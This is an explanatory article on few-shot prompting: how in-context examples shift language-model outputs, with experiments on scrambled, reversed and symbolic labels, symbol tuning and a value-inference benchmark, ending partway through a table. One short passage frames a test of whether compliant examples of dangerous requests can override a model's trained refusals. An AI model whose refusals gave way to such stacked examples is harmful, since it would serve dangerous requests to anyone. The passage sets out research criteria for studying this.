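# Few-shot prompting: what in-context examples can and cannot change in a language model

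## What few-shot prompting is, and what it means to change a model

Few-shot prompting is a way of getting a language model to perform a task by putting a few worked examples in its input, without retraining it. The user writes out some questions with their answers, adds a new question without one, and the model continues the text. The practice became widely known in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, and people still use it to make models sort documents, translate, extract data or answer in a fixed style. Experiments have produced mixed evidence for the common view that the examples only supply surface patterns to imitate, and cannot override behavior that developers trained into the model on purpose, such as refusing dangerous requests.

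### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes from those weights and one input, so a new input gives new activations. A few-shot prompt changes the activations but not the weights.

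Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, developers start from random weights and adjust them until the model gives high probability to the tokens that really do come next in an enormous body of text. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the quantity to maximise as

L(U) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁ ; Θ)

where uᵢ is a token, k is the number of preceding tokens that the model can use, and Θ stands for the weights. The result is a base model. Post-training then continues on narrower material: first good answers to imitate, then rewards for answers that people prefer or that a program can check. This turns the base model into an assistant and gives it trained norms, meaning standing tendencies such as honesty, refusal of harmful requests or a particular persona.

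A base model may not answer a question even when its weights contain the answer. Hewitt's *Postraining I*, lecture notes from Columbia University, gives the example input "What year was Columbia University founded?" Web pages often list questions in a row, so the most likely continuation may well be another question, perhaps about Princeton. Hewitt's remedy is to put a question about Harvard in front, followed by a year, which makes a year the likely continuation for Columbia too. (Hewitt gives 1640 for Harvard, which was founded in 1636, but the example only has to show that a year comes next.) Hewitt calls this effect "pattern repetition".

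### A complete prompt

Here is a few-shot prompt for judging film reviews:

```
Review: A warm, funny film with a wonderful cast.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Two hours of my life that I will never get back.
Sentiment: negative

Review: I left the cinema grinning.
Sentiment: positive

Review: The plot is dull and the jokes fall flat.
Sentiment:
```

A capable model continues with "negative". The three labelled reviews are in-context examples, which many papers call demonstrations, exemplars or shots. A zero-shot prompt has no examples and usually has an instruction instead, such as "Classify this review as positive or negative". A one-shot prompt has one example, and a many-shot prompt has dozens to thousands. Researchers often build prompts like the one above from SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. One such prompt, in *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024), labels "the part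 where nothing 's happening" as negative and leaves "a smile on your face" for the model to label.

In Hewitt's notation, a model without examples draws its answer ŷ to an input x from p_θ(y | x), where θ again stands for the weights. With k examples it draws from

ŷ ~ p_θ(y | x, (x⁽¹⁾, y⁽¹⁾), …, (x⁽ᵏ⁾, y⁽ᵏ⁾))

The examples are to the right of the bar, so the probability is conditional on them. Both expressions have the same θ.

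### What GPT-3 showed

Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), in *The Prompt Report*, a survey of the field, trace the use of prompts with text-generating models back to 2018, before GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made in-context examples central to prompting in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They objected that fine-tuning, the usual method at the time, needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for every new task, while a person can often manage with a short instruction or a couple of examples. They trained GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type, and tested it with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit in its window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100.

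Some of their results, set against the best earlier systems they list:

| Task | No examples | One | Several | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge), % correct | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions), % correct | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage), % correct | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Winograd (ambiguous pronouns), % correct | 88.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 90.1 |
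| Romanian to English, BLEU | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 39.9 |

(BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with a human one.)

Brown and colleagues drew a fairly measured conclusion from this. Few-shot GPT-3 was sometimes competitive with fine-tuned systems, and the gap between few-shot and zero-shot scores often grew with model size, which they took as a hint that larger models make better use of examples. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. A fine-tuned BERT-Large, a much smaller and older model, scored 69.0, but the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. On one of the eight tasks, deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance, and none of the prompt rewordings they tried produced a strong result.

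The effect of the examples varied across the tasks in the table, though. For Romanian, a single translated sentence nearly doubled the score. Since nobody can learn Romanian from one sentence, the ability must already have been in the weights, and the example brought it out. In LAMBADA, the correct answer is always one word, the last of the passage, but the passage alone doesn't indicate this, so a language model gives some probability to longer continuations that would also make sense. When Brown and colleagues recast the task as filling in a blank and showed several completed blanks, accuracy rose by ten points. One completed blank gave lower accuracy than none, and they guessed that a model needs several to recognise the pattern. On Winograd, the examples made almost no difference.

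### Four things that examples might change

"The examples changed the model's behaviour" can therefore mean that they changed the form of the answer, the choice among tasks the model can already do, the rule it applies, or its trained norms. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

#### The form of the answer

Without examples, a base model might follow the fourth film review with "I would wait for the DVD", whereas with them it writes "negative". To measure this kind of change, *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) sorts responses by whether they express one of the permitted labels and whether they use the required format. It then compares each response with and without examples. If a response becomes correct because it moved into the permitted set or format, the paper counts that gain towards form. The rest is "discrimination", which the paper calculates from responses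 that had the proper form both times. It takes the number that went from wrong to right, subtracts the number that went from right to wrong, and divides the result by the total number of test items.

Suppose a model is given 100 reviews to label. Without examples, it gives a proper label to 70, of which 60 are correct, and produces rambling text for the other 30. With examples, it labels all 100, getting the same 60 right as well as 26 of those 30. Accuracy rises from 60% to 86%. The discrimination score for this gain is zero, so it counts only as a change of form, even though the model looks much better at judging reviews.

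#### The choice among tasks

Given a film review, a model could judge its sentiment, summarise it, translate it or write the next one. Examples can settle which. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this task recognition and define it exactly. The model's prediction depends on the example inputs and on the example labels, but not on which label goes with which input:

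p(y | x_test, {xᵢ, yᵢ}) = p(y | x_test, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

We can apply this definition by randomly assigning the labels "positive" and "negative" to the three reviews, then testing the model on new ones. If it still judges them well above chance, it isn't getting the rule from the pairs. The prompt has only indicated which task to do, and the model could already do it.

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) gives an early statement of this idea, which it calls task location. In its French-to-English experiments, when the model failed zero-shot, it often had not attempted a translation at all. The paper predicts that with those failures removed from the average, prompts with no examples would score about the same as prompts with 64. Such a failure is arguably also one of form, so the line between form and task choice is not sharp, but on either reading the examples add no skill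 at translating.

#### The rule

Suppose the film prompt labels every review that mentions the cast "positive", whatever the reviewer thought of the film. To answer correctly, a model has to work out from the example pairs which feature of a review determines its label. Pan and colleagues use the term "task learning" for the ability to pick up a new mapping. A model shows this ability if its answers to new reviews change to match when we keep the example reviews and label words the same and change only which label goes with which review. This is the opposite of the result that would show task recognition. The most informative new reviews are those for which the old and new rules give different answers.

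Pan and colleagues used a cleaner version. They replaced the label words with digits, letters or symbols and assigned these at random for each prompt, because they had found that even "0" leans towards "negative" after pretraining. The model can then learn what each symbol means only from the pairs. They note that a model that passes may still be matching the pattern to a concept it acquired in pretraining, which could count as an advanced form of task recognition. That seems right, since a model that learns that "7" stands for a bad review has learned a new name for a distinction it could already make. The experiment does not test whether a model can learn a distinction it never had before, which would be a bigger change.

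#### Trained norms

The examples could instead be dangerous requests, each followed by a compliant answer, with one more request at the end. If an assistant complies with that last request but refuses it when it appears alone, the examples have overridden a trained norm. For this conclusion to hold, a prompt of the same length full of harmless examples should not have the same effect, since otherwise the length may be the cause. The assistant should also comply with requests unlike those in the examples, since otherwise it may only be continuing a narrow pattern.

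The 2020 results on labels and translations cannot show how well a refusal holds up against a page of counterexamples, because the GPT-3 that Brown and colleagues tested was a base model. It had no post-training and so no trained norms to override.

### Why "learning" is a disputed word

This is usually called in-context learning, which covers any change in a model's answers that comes from material in the prompt while the weights stay fixed. Many researchers dislike the word "learning". If a user deletes the three film reviews and sends only the fourth, the model is exactly what it was before. A chatbot seems to remember earlier turns only because software resends the conversation each time. Van Duijn and colleagues list this lack of memory as a disadvantage of the method. They say the method is not training, but they still call it learning because the model gets its answer from the examples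 provided.

Schulhoff and colleagues call the word "learning" "misleading", because a prompt may simply specify a task. For example, a request to translate "cheese" into French counts as in-context learning under the broad definition, which includes plain instructions, but the model surely knew the French word already. Brown and colleagues, who popularised the term, described a spectrum from recognising a familiar task to acquiring a skill from scratch, and thought that different tasks probably fall at different points on it. Translation clearly had to come from pretraining, while unscrambling words and using made-up words looked to them like the best candidates for something new.

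Later work hasn't settled the matter. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, prove that if pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model can efficiently pick up one of those tasks from examples in its input. They conclude that the model is identifying the task more than learning it. De Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning counts as learning in the mathematical sense, while granting that the model does not explicitly encode what the prompt shows it. Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but falls short of running an independent symbolic algorithm.

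*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that running a standard model with a context is mathematically equivalent to running it without that context but with a small adjustment to some of its weights. This weakens the objection that prompting doesn't change a model because the weights stay the same. The stored weights are still untouched, though, so the equivalence doesn't imply a permanent change.

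Whether a model learns from few-shot prompting depends partly on what "learning" means. If learning has to last beyond the prompt, the model does not learn. But if it means taking a rule from the examples that the model would not have applied otherwise, experiments can test whether that happens.

Developers who want a lasting effect can use a soft prompt, an adapter or fine-tuning. A soft prompt is a set of trained vectors placed before the input like tokens, though the vectors need not match any word. An adapter is a small set of trained parameters added to a model whose original weights stay frozen. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's own weights, and full fine-tuning changes all of them. Each method requires data and a training run, but the developer can save the result and reuse it, whereas the three film reviews have to be included in the prompt again with every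 new review.

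## Experiments that scramble or reverse the labels

Researchers usually test whether a model infers a rule from its examples by keeping the film reviews the same and changing the labels. They assign "positive" and "negative" at random, reverse every label, or replace both words with meaningless symbols such as "foo" and "bar". The model has a semantic prior, meaning that it takes "positive" to stand for praise before it reads any examples. Reversed labels, which most papers call flipped labels, contradict that prior, while symbols make it useless.

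### The accuracy each hypothesis predicts

Suppose a model judges 95% of new reviews correctly from its semantic prior alone, and could apply a rule from the examples just as reliably. Its accuracy should then depend on what it uses:

| Labels in the examples | Uses only its prior | Uses only the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95% | 95% |
| Random | 95% | about 50% |
| All reversed | 95% | 5% |
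| Symbols | 50% | 95% |

In the first three rows, "positive" counts as the correct answer for a favourable review, regardless of the labels in the examples. In the last row, the correct answer is the symbol paired with favourable reviews in the examples.

Random labels are a weaker test than reversed labels, which all support the opposite of the usual rule. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones are right by chance, so the evidence for the usual rule and for its opposite roughly cancels out. A model that gives weight to both the examples and its prior will then still answer from the prior.

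A score of 50% on reversed labels is hard to interpret. A model that abandons its prior without picking up the new rule will guess, and so score 50%. But a model might also follow the examples for some reviews and its prior for the rest. If it follows the examples for a share w of the reviews, and its accuracy with correct labels is a, its accuracy A with reversed labels is

A = (1 − w)a + w(1 − a), which gives w = (a − A) / (2a − 1)

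With a = 95% and w = 50%, the accuracy A is also 50%. A model that guesses would have the same accuracy, so w is best read as how far a model has moved from its prior towards the examples.

### Random labels

The best-known result in this area is that random labels do very little harm. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models, ranging from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets (only six for the two largest models). Each prompt had 16 examples. They scored every model with both a direct method, which compares the probability of each label given the input, and a channel method, which compares the probability of the input given each label. Random labels typically lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In a follow-up with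 two of the models, they made every label wrong, and the examples kept at least 92% of their benefit in three out of four cases. The exception was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, which lost nearly 10 points in classification.

Other parts of the examples did matter. Replacing the example inputs with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points with the direct method, but by at most 2 with the channel method, where the model never has to produce a label. With the labels removed and only the inputs kept, the examples were overall no better than none. So the models seemed to pick up the kind of text, the permitted answers and the layout from the examples, but hardly anything from which label went with which input.

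A reply soon followed. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter (2022)* fits a straight line to accuracy as the percentage of correct labels changes. Averaged over 17 datasets, the slope in the paper's own set-up was about 0.31, which means that going from all correct to all wrong labels cost about 31 points. The slope for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, for one on hate speech. The paper also asks how much of the benefit of examples depends on correct pairing:

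(accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no examples)

If a model's accuracy on film reviews is 60% with no examples, 84% with randomly labeled examples and 90% with correctly labeled ones, correct pairing accounts for 6 of the 30 percentage points gained, or a fifth of the benefit.

The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they measured different things. The channel method makes a model less sensitive to wrong labels, and Min and colleagues relied on it for some of their headline results. Averaging over datasets also hides the ones where labels matter a great deal. The datasets with slopes below 0.1 were mostly ones that the models could barely do even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower accuracy much.

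Accuracy also ignores confidence. If a model's probability for the right label drops from 95% to 60%, its accuracy doesn't change. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, 2023) therefore also measured the probabilities, using the Llama and Falcon families of open models and every number of examples from zero to as many as would fit in the prompt. Random labels almost always made the probabilities worse on tasks that a model could do at all. Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, the most capable model they tested, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. They point out that 16 examples are too few to show the full effect, which grows as the prompt gets longer, and that GPT-3 was the only model above 20 billion weights in the 2022 experiments.

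All of these models are now outdated, and newer replications disagree. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) tested seven models of around a billion weights, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. On tasks such as sentiment and hate speech, accuracy varied a lot with the share of correct labels, and when a quarter or fewer were correct, adding examples lowered it. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports replicating the original result on small base models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. The results may differ because Liu's tasks are very easy, such as deciding whether "barks, fetches sticks" describes a dog or a cat. Most of the models could do these without examples, so they had a strong prior to rely on.

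Liu also found that labels matter a lot when they are all the same. When all eight examples had the label "cat", six models with up to 8 billion weights got at most 12% of the dog descriptions right. Qwen3-8B got 42% right with seven "cat" labels and one "dog", and 0% when all eight were "cat". A model that learned from the examples would also make this mistake, because "always answer cat" fits all eight of them.

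A variant with nonsense labels is more informative. Liu randomly assigned five made-up labels, such as "vex" and "orb", to the examples. Although this left no rule to find, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". This strongly supports the 2022 finding that examples show a model which answers are permitted. Liu concludes that in-context learning is retrieving an answer from the labels in the prompt. That conclusion is too strong, because a model still has to choose among those labels, and this experiment gave it no basis for choosing.

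### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan and colleagues used symbols with a consistent meaning to test task learning, because such symbols give task learning a basis. They also used random labels, which test only task recognition. They ran both tests on 16 classification datasets, with models ranging from 350 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion.

Random-label accuracy was about the same regardless of model size or number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples, so recognising a task seems to require little capability. With symbols as labels, small models did poorly however many examples they had, but large ones improved steadily with more. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with the real, correct labels. The improvement was smaller on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence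 follows from another.

These results explain much of the disagreement over random labels. A small model with a short prompt can recognise the task but can't learn a new mapping, so scrambling the pairs has little effect on it. A large model with a longer prompt does use the pairs, so scrambling them hurts it more. The two abilities may even interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that they compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

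Experiments that replace labels with arbitrary symbols don't show whether a model can learn a new distinction or only a new name for one it already knows. Kossen and colleagues tested this with private messages that two of them had exchanged. The prompt contained messages labelled by author, and the model had to identify who wrote the next one. Because the messages were never public, the model can't have learned these two people's styles in pretraining, though it may well have learned how writing styles differ in general. All the models except one small Falcon did better than guessing, and larger Llama 2 models did better than smaller ones. This is probably the best evidence in this group that examples can supply a rule not already in the weights, though it comes from a single task with two writers.

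### Reversed labels

Models learn a new label more easily than they unlearn an old one. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, reversed the labels in six two-way classification tasks, including film reviews, with 16 examples per label. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% accuracy with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones. A model that followed the reversed labels perfectly would have fallen to 9.7%, so the formula above gives w = 84%, meaning that text-davinci-002 had mostly adopted the new rule. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while smaller models mostly stayed at or above 50%.

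They concluded that only large models can override a semantic prior. This claim is partly circular, because GPT-3's accuracy on reversed labels never fell below chance, even with 175 billion weights, and the paper classes every GPT-3 model as "small" because they all behaved alike. PaLM provides a fairer comparison, because its three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion weights) had the same training data. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently? (2024)* later repeated the experiment with 16 examples on other families of base and chat models, and reversed labels again affected the larger models more.

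Wei and colleagues also tested Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM after instruction tuning, a form of post-training on tasks phrased as instructions. Flan-PaLM never scored below chance on reversed labels, so it never properly followed them. But it did better than PaLM when the labels were "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the smallest model. Instruction tuning had apparently improved the model's ability to learn a mapping, but strengthened its reliance on the usual meanings of words even more. This can't be true of all post-training, because text-davinci-002, the model that scored 22.5%, had also been trained to follow instructions.

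Kossen and colleagues dispute both halves of the claim about size. In their experiments, small models also shifted towards reversed labels, and large models never fully adopted them. As examples accumulated, predictions under the reversed rule became clearly better than guessing, but then levelled off with the model still much less certain than under the normal rule. This plateau appeared across models and tasks, even when the prompt was full. Telling the model explicitly that the labels were reversed helped at first, but made no difference once there were many examples. Models learned arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" more slowly than the usual labels but faster than reversed ones, regardless of which letter stood for which class, as one would expect if the meanings of the label words are what make the reversed rule hard to learn.

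Another experiment switched the rule halfway through a prompt. A model that had seen equal numbers of normal and reversed examples tended to follow whichever kind came last. So a model's answer depends on the position of the reversed examples as well as their number.

### Symbol tuning

If a model relies on the usual meanings of labels because its training rewarded it for doing so, different training should reduce that reliance. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on prompts with the instructions removed and the labels replaced by arbitrary symbols. The prompts came from 22 datasets, with 2 to 10 examples per label, and the symbols came from a pool of about 30,000. Only the input-label pairs in such a prompt show what the task is, so the model can reduce its training error only by using them.

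The tests used 11 other datasets and symbols that the model had not seen in this training. When the prompt had an instruction but no meaningful labels, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 58.2% for the model with 8 billion weights and from 70.7% to 80.0% for the one with 540 billion. On ordinary prompts with meaningful labels, the smaller model lost 6 to 7 points, while the larger one gained slightly.

Symbol tuning included no reversed labels, but it improved performance on tests where the reversed label counts as correct. Flan-PaLM scored well below 50% on these tests, and symbol tuning added 26.5 points at 8 billion weights, 33.7 at 62 billion and 34.0 at 540 billion. The tuned models clearly followed the reversed rule on a few datasets, but on average they were still not significantly better than guessing. This was roughly the level of the original PaLM before instruction tuning, which suggests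 that developers can increase or decrease how readily a model follows contrary examples. Symbol tuning took a few thousand training steps at most.

### Reversed labels on newer models

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, November 2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. It reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for eight open models of 1 to 12 billion weights on all eight tasks tested. But the paper defines an override as a prediction that matches both the true label and the reversed label. These labels always differ, so no prediction can qualify, and even a model that followed the reversed examples perfectly would score zero.

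The accuracies in the paper's appendix are more useful. These are for film reviews from SST-2, with eight examples, and the last column applies the formula for w:

| Model | Correct labels | Reversed labels | Movement towards examples (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9% | 37.4% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 92.5% | 47.4% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 52.1% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 90.7% | 55.8% | 43% |
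| Mistral 7B, instruct | 91.8% | 60.9% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruct | 93.1% | 63.0% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruct | 84.2% | 66.9% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruct | 90.7% | 81.6% | 11% |

These models respond to reversed labels, some of them strongly, but none comes close to a complete flip. The base version of Llama 3.1 moved further than the instruct version, in line with the Flan-PaLM result. Size alone predicts little, since the Gemma model with 4 billion weights moved less than the one with 1 billion. Examples may also have a larger effect than these prompts show. Each prompt began with an instruction to classify the review as "POS" or "NEG", which restates the ordinary meaning of the labels, and eight examples are not many. The Llama base model's accuracy was still 66.4% with four reversed examples, so most of the drop came with the last four.

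Wang and colleagues tested seven models of about a billion weights and came to the opposite conclusion, that all of them can learn a reversed rule. This result also needs careful reading, because they count the reversed label as correct and report the gain over a prompt with no examples. A model with 90% accuracy on ordinary labels starts at 10% on this scale. If examples bring it up to 45%, it has gained 35 points but still gives the ordinary answer more often than the reversed one.

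*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, November 2026) is the clearest replication so far. Gao and Gao tested Qwen3 base models in four sizes, with twelve examples per prompt and simple distinctions such as animals versus food. They ran each prompt once with normal labels and once with the label words swapped. Each time they measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the label that the examples call for minus that of the other label. They then split the margin into a part R that follows the examples and a part P that follows the meaning of the label words. The margin is R + P with normal labels and R − P with reversed labels, where the two parts oppose each other.

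| Weights | Margin, normal labels | Margin, reversed labels | R (examples) | P (word meaning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The 2023 finding about size therefore holds within this family. The table shows that larger models have a stronger prior, but that the influence of the examples grows faster with size. In the smallest model the two are about equal, so reversed labels cancel the prior. The table also fits the plateau that Kossen and colleagues described. The largest model tends to follow the reversed examples, but with far less confidence. A margin of 1.05 corresponds to odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of the reversed label, whereas 6.74 corresponds to about 850 to 1 in favour of the normal one.

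Gao and Gao also measured the instruct version of the model with 4 billion weights. R rose to 7.30 and P to 6.75, so post-training made both about two and a half times as large and left their ratio nearly unchanged. With reversed labels, the examples still had slightly more influence. This effect is milder than in Flan-PaLM and, together with the Llama comparison, suggests that the effect of post-training depends on the recipe.

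None of these replications used a model with more than 12 billion parameters. If the trend with size continues, the leading commercial models should follow reversed labels more readily than any model in the tables, but these experiments don't test that.

### Whether more examples remove the plateau

The obvious way to strengthen the effect of in-context labels is to add more examples. Kossen and colleagues had already filled their models' context windows, so the plateau was a practical limit for those models. Later models accept much longer prompts. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues used hundreds of examples or more, and their abstract describes such prompts as effective at overriding biases from pretraining. Liu cites the paper for this claim, while Krishna Kumar cites it for nearly the opposite one, that smaller models struggle to override label meanings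 even with hundreds of examples. Both could be true if the outcome depends on model size, which would fit the Qwen3 results.

Later evidence on longer prompts is less encouraging, though it comes from examples with correct answers. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2 to 27 billion weights. Extra examples in the prompt barely helped these models. Across 23 difficult tasks, the largest Gemma averaged 64.6% with 30 examples available and 64.2% with about 150.

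Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger commercial model from 2024, did benefit from more examples on an artificial task devised by Agarwal and colleagues. The model reads a string of 20 zeros and ones and has to write "Even" or "Odd" for each digit. Bornschein and colleagues confirmed that its accuracy rose with the number of examples. With 100 examples, it got about 20% of strings completely correct. The examples only had to supply an unfamiliar rule, not overcome a familiar meaning, so the result doesn't show that the model would call a good film "negative" after reading enough reviews with reversed labels.

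## Experiments that separate a surface feature from the rule behind it

A model can use the pairing of inputs and labels and still pick up a different rule from the one the user intended. Suppose every favourable review in the film prompt ends with an exclamation mark and every unfavourable one with a full stop. Labelling by opinion and labelling by punctuation then fit the examples equally well. To see which rule a model follows, researchers test it on reviews where the two rules give different labels, such as a favourable review that ends with a full stop.

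Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, turned this idea into a general measurement. They take two features, h₁ and h₂, each of which assigns 0 or 1 to any text x. If y is the label, then

h₁(x) = h₂(x) = y in every example, and h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x) in every test item

The score for h₁ is the percentage of test items on which the model's answer matches h₁(x), and the score for h₂ is the remaining percentage. A model with no preference scores 50% on both.

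Bayes' rule shows what such a score means. For an ideal learner choosing between the two rules,

P(h₁ | examples) / P(h₂ | examples) = [P(h₁) / P(h₂)] × [P(examples | h₁) / P(examples | h₂)]

Both rules predict every label, so the last ratio is 1 and the examples leave the odds unchanged. The learner's answer therefore depends on which rule it favoured before reading them. Neither answer is an error in reasoning, and neither shows that a model cannot follow the other rule.

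Si and colleagues gave 16 examples, labelled "0" and "1", to the original GPT-3 and to text-davinci-002, its instruction-tuned relative. Both models generally labelled reviews by sentiment rather than by length, final punctuation or whether they contained the word "food". This is some evidence against the view that examples only pass on surface patterns. But on tasks with pairs of texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-3 tended to follow shallow features such as shared words, while text-davinci-002 followed the meaning. The feature a model follows by default therefore depends on the task and on the model's training.

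### The Deep Value Benchmark

Models do much worse in the best-known recent use of this design, *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025). It tests whether a model that sees a person's past choices picks up the value behind them or a surface feature that happened to accompany that value. The benchmark uses 11 values, such as honesty, justice and respect for tradition, and 20 surface preferences, such as formal or informal address.

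One of their trials concerns a fictional user who is choosing between AI assistants for legal work. The prompt describes four past choices and then a new one:

| | One assistant | Other assistant | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four examples | Avoids harm, sends frequent updates | Corrects past errors, sends updates only when needed | Always the first |
| Test question | Avoids harm, sends updates only when needed | Corrects errors, sends frequent updates | The model must predict it |

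A model will predict the first assistant if it attributes the past choices to a concern about harm, and the second if it attributes them to a liking for updates. The examples vary which assistant is Option A, so a model can't succeed by repeating a letter.

The Deep Value Generalization Rate (DVGR) is the share of test questions on which the model predicts the choice that matches the value:

DVGR = (1/K) Σᵢ 1[predictionᵢ = (v₁, s₂)]

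K is the number of test questions, v₁ is the value the user preferred in the examples, and s₂ is the surface feature the user rejected in them. The bracket equals 1 when the prediction matches and 0 otherwise, so random guessing scores 0.50.

Each of nine models received 12,000 test questions. On average, the models followed the underlying value 30% of the time and the surface feature about 70% of the time, and all nine followed the value less than half the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues then repeated a sample of the trials with two changes to the prompt. In one, they asked for a 50-word step-by-step rationale before the answer. In the other, they told the model to "defer to the user's underlying values" if these conflicted with shallow preferences.

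| Model | Standard prompt | Step by step | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
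| All models | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate, possibly because the rationales often mentioned the surface features. Model size had no consistent effect. The smaller model had the higher rate in three of the five comparisons within a model family, and the larger model did in the other two.

More examples did not help either. The rate was 0.31 with the shortest prompts (four or five examples; the paper gives both numbers) and 0.30 with both 20 and 40 examples. An ideal learner's rate would also stay flat, because every example fits both explanations and adding more does not help to choose between them. Ashkinaze and colleagues nevertheless present the flat rate as a shortcoming of the models.

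The result from the instruction to follow values is harder to dismiss, because the instruction tells the model which explanation to use, and the average still rose only to 0.33. The models could recognise the values in the text. When told which value a user preferred, they picked the option the user would choose 95% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that models have trouble inferring the value from a series of choices. That is plausible, but the prompts behind the 95% figure contained no past choices, so there was no competing surface pattern. When past choices were included, the models may have inferred the value and still followed the surface pattern.

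How noticeable each feature is may matter a lot. In the legal trial, the frequency of the assistant's updates is explicit in every option, but the two values, avoiding mistakes and correcting them, are harder to tell apart. An assistant that fixes errors in a draft arguably prevents harm too. The rate also varied by value, reaching 0.51 for respect for tradition and 0.42 for universalism (concern for everyone's welfare). Models did better on values they rated as conceptually distinct from others, which fits this explanation, although the analysis is only correlational.

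The value-based answer also may not be the right one. Someone who has chosen frequent updates 40 times may just like frequent updates. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that values don't always guide choices, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rates. Their checks with human participants don't settle the question. People matched options to values very reliably, but they had been told the values first. Nobody took the test itself, so there is no human score to compare with 0.30.

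Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that the perfect overlap between value and surface feature is a worst case. A real person's choices would usually include a few that separate the two. The models are also old. The newest dates from April 2025, and nobody seems to have published benchmark results for later ones, so the 0.30 shouldn't be applied to current systems.

### Repeated and counting answers

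A surface pattern can also lie in the answers alone. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, wrote prompts in which all the example answers are correct but also repeat or count upward. The test question then breaks the pattern:

| Task | Examples | Their answers | Test question | Pattern gives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 32 | 1, 2, 3, … | 68 − 62 | 33 | 6 |
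| Algebra | 4 | 83 every time | 89 = 73 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Reading code | 8 | 10 every time | Print x after 22 + 13 | 10 | 35 |
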